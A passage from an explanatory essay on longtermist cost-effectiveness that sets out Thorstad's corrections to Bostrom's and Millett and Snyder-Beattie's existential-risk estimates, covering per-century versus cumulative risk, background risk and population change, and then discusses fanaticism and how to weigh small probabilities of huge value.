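One mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. In 2013, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. This is correct if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the billion years. But Thorstad points out that, if the risk is constant, humanity would need to bring it below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. If the risk is now 20% per century, that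 means making it around 100,000 times lower, which is a large reduction.

How much this matters depends on what people already believe about later risk. If they give 10% credence to the hazard that falls by 1% a year for ever, reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save about nine million lives in expectation. Bostrom's figure would then be eleven times too high, a much smaller error than Thorstad finds under constant risk. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about whether risk will fall after a time of perils.

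The next mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk that an action doesn't affect. Thorstad examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit from spending $250 billion to cut existential risk from biology by 1%. They assumed that preventing a catastrophe would preserve a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. But if the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, or 4 × 10¹² life-years, because something else will probably kill everybody.

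With the most favourable estimate of biological risk, the original cost was about 13 cents per life-year saved. Accounting for a total risk of 20% raises it to $50. Assuming as well that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century raises it to $250. Thorstad compares this with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. With a lower estimate of biological risk, the same two corrections raise the cost from $31 to about $60,000.

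Existential risk still matters after these corrections. In the Simple Model, a 10% cut in risk yields 80 billion life-years, which at $100 per life-year would justify spending up to $8 trillion. Nobody knows whether that amount could buy such a cut.

The choice between a permanent regime and closing the vulnerability depends heavily on background risk, because making cheap weapons harmless has enormous long-run value only if people also deal with the other dangers. The best row in the running example assumes a total risk of 0.01% per century. That is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, so every danger that people create would have to almost vanish. If other dangers, such as war or AI, instead kept adding 1% per century, the future after closure would be worth about 98*v*, compared with 56*v* under the permanent regime when only attacks are counted. Raising the chance of closure by one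 percentage point would then be worth about 0.3*v* instead of 63*v*, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would again be worth more.

The remaining mistake is to ignore how the population will change. Bostrom called a population of a billion a conservative assumption, but Thorstad notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below that. If it settled at 100 million, each later century would contain a tenth as many lives as a population of a billion would give. On a view that adds up the value of every life, the benefit of reaching those centuries would also be a tenth as large.

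### Small probabilities of huge value

The reply based on small credences works because a very long future can be valuable enough to outweigh its improbability. This reasoning becomes hard to accept in extreme cases. Suppose somebody claims that the risk will fall to one in ten billion per century after two dangerous centuries, and we give the claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true. In the running example, that chance adds about 160*v* to the value of a 10% cut, as much as certainty that the risk will fall to 0.01%. A claim of even lower risk would add more at the same credence.

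Rethink Priorities warns that anyone who justifies existential risk work only by the AI version of the time of perils would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. They might need a "fanatical" decision theory, which recommends gambles with tiny chances of enormous value. Theories that give more weight to avoiding risk, or give less weight to small probabilities, would reduce the influence of the best outcomes.

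A limit on the length of the future removes some of the difficulty. If humanity can't last more than a billion years, then even if the claim about one in ten billion is true, the future lasts at most ten million centuries. A one-in-a-million chance of a future that long adds only about 0.16*v*. Expansion into space could raise the limit, though, so the difficulty returns for people who think it is likely.

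Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake too. If 10,000 people each lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, together they would lower it by a full percentage point, yet under a rule that ignores chances that small, none of their efforts would be worthwhile. The 1% and 10% credences discussed above are also far larger than one in a million, and people routinely insure their homes against events with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year.

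People should give small chances of bad outcomes the same weight as small chances of good ones. Suppose a surveillance programme adds one in a thousand to the chance of the very long future in the best row. On its own, that gain is worth about 10*v* and might justify harsh measures. But if the programme also adds one in a thousand to the chance of an equally long tyranny, in which each century is as bad as an ordinary one is good, the expected loss cancels the gain.
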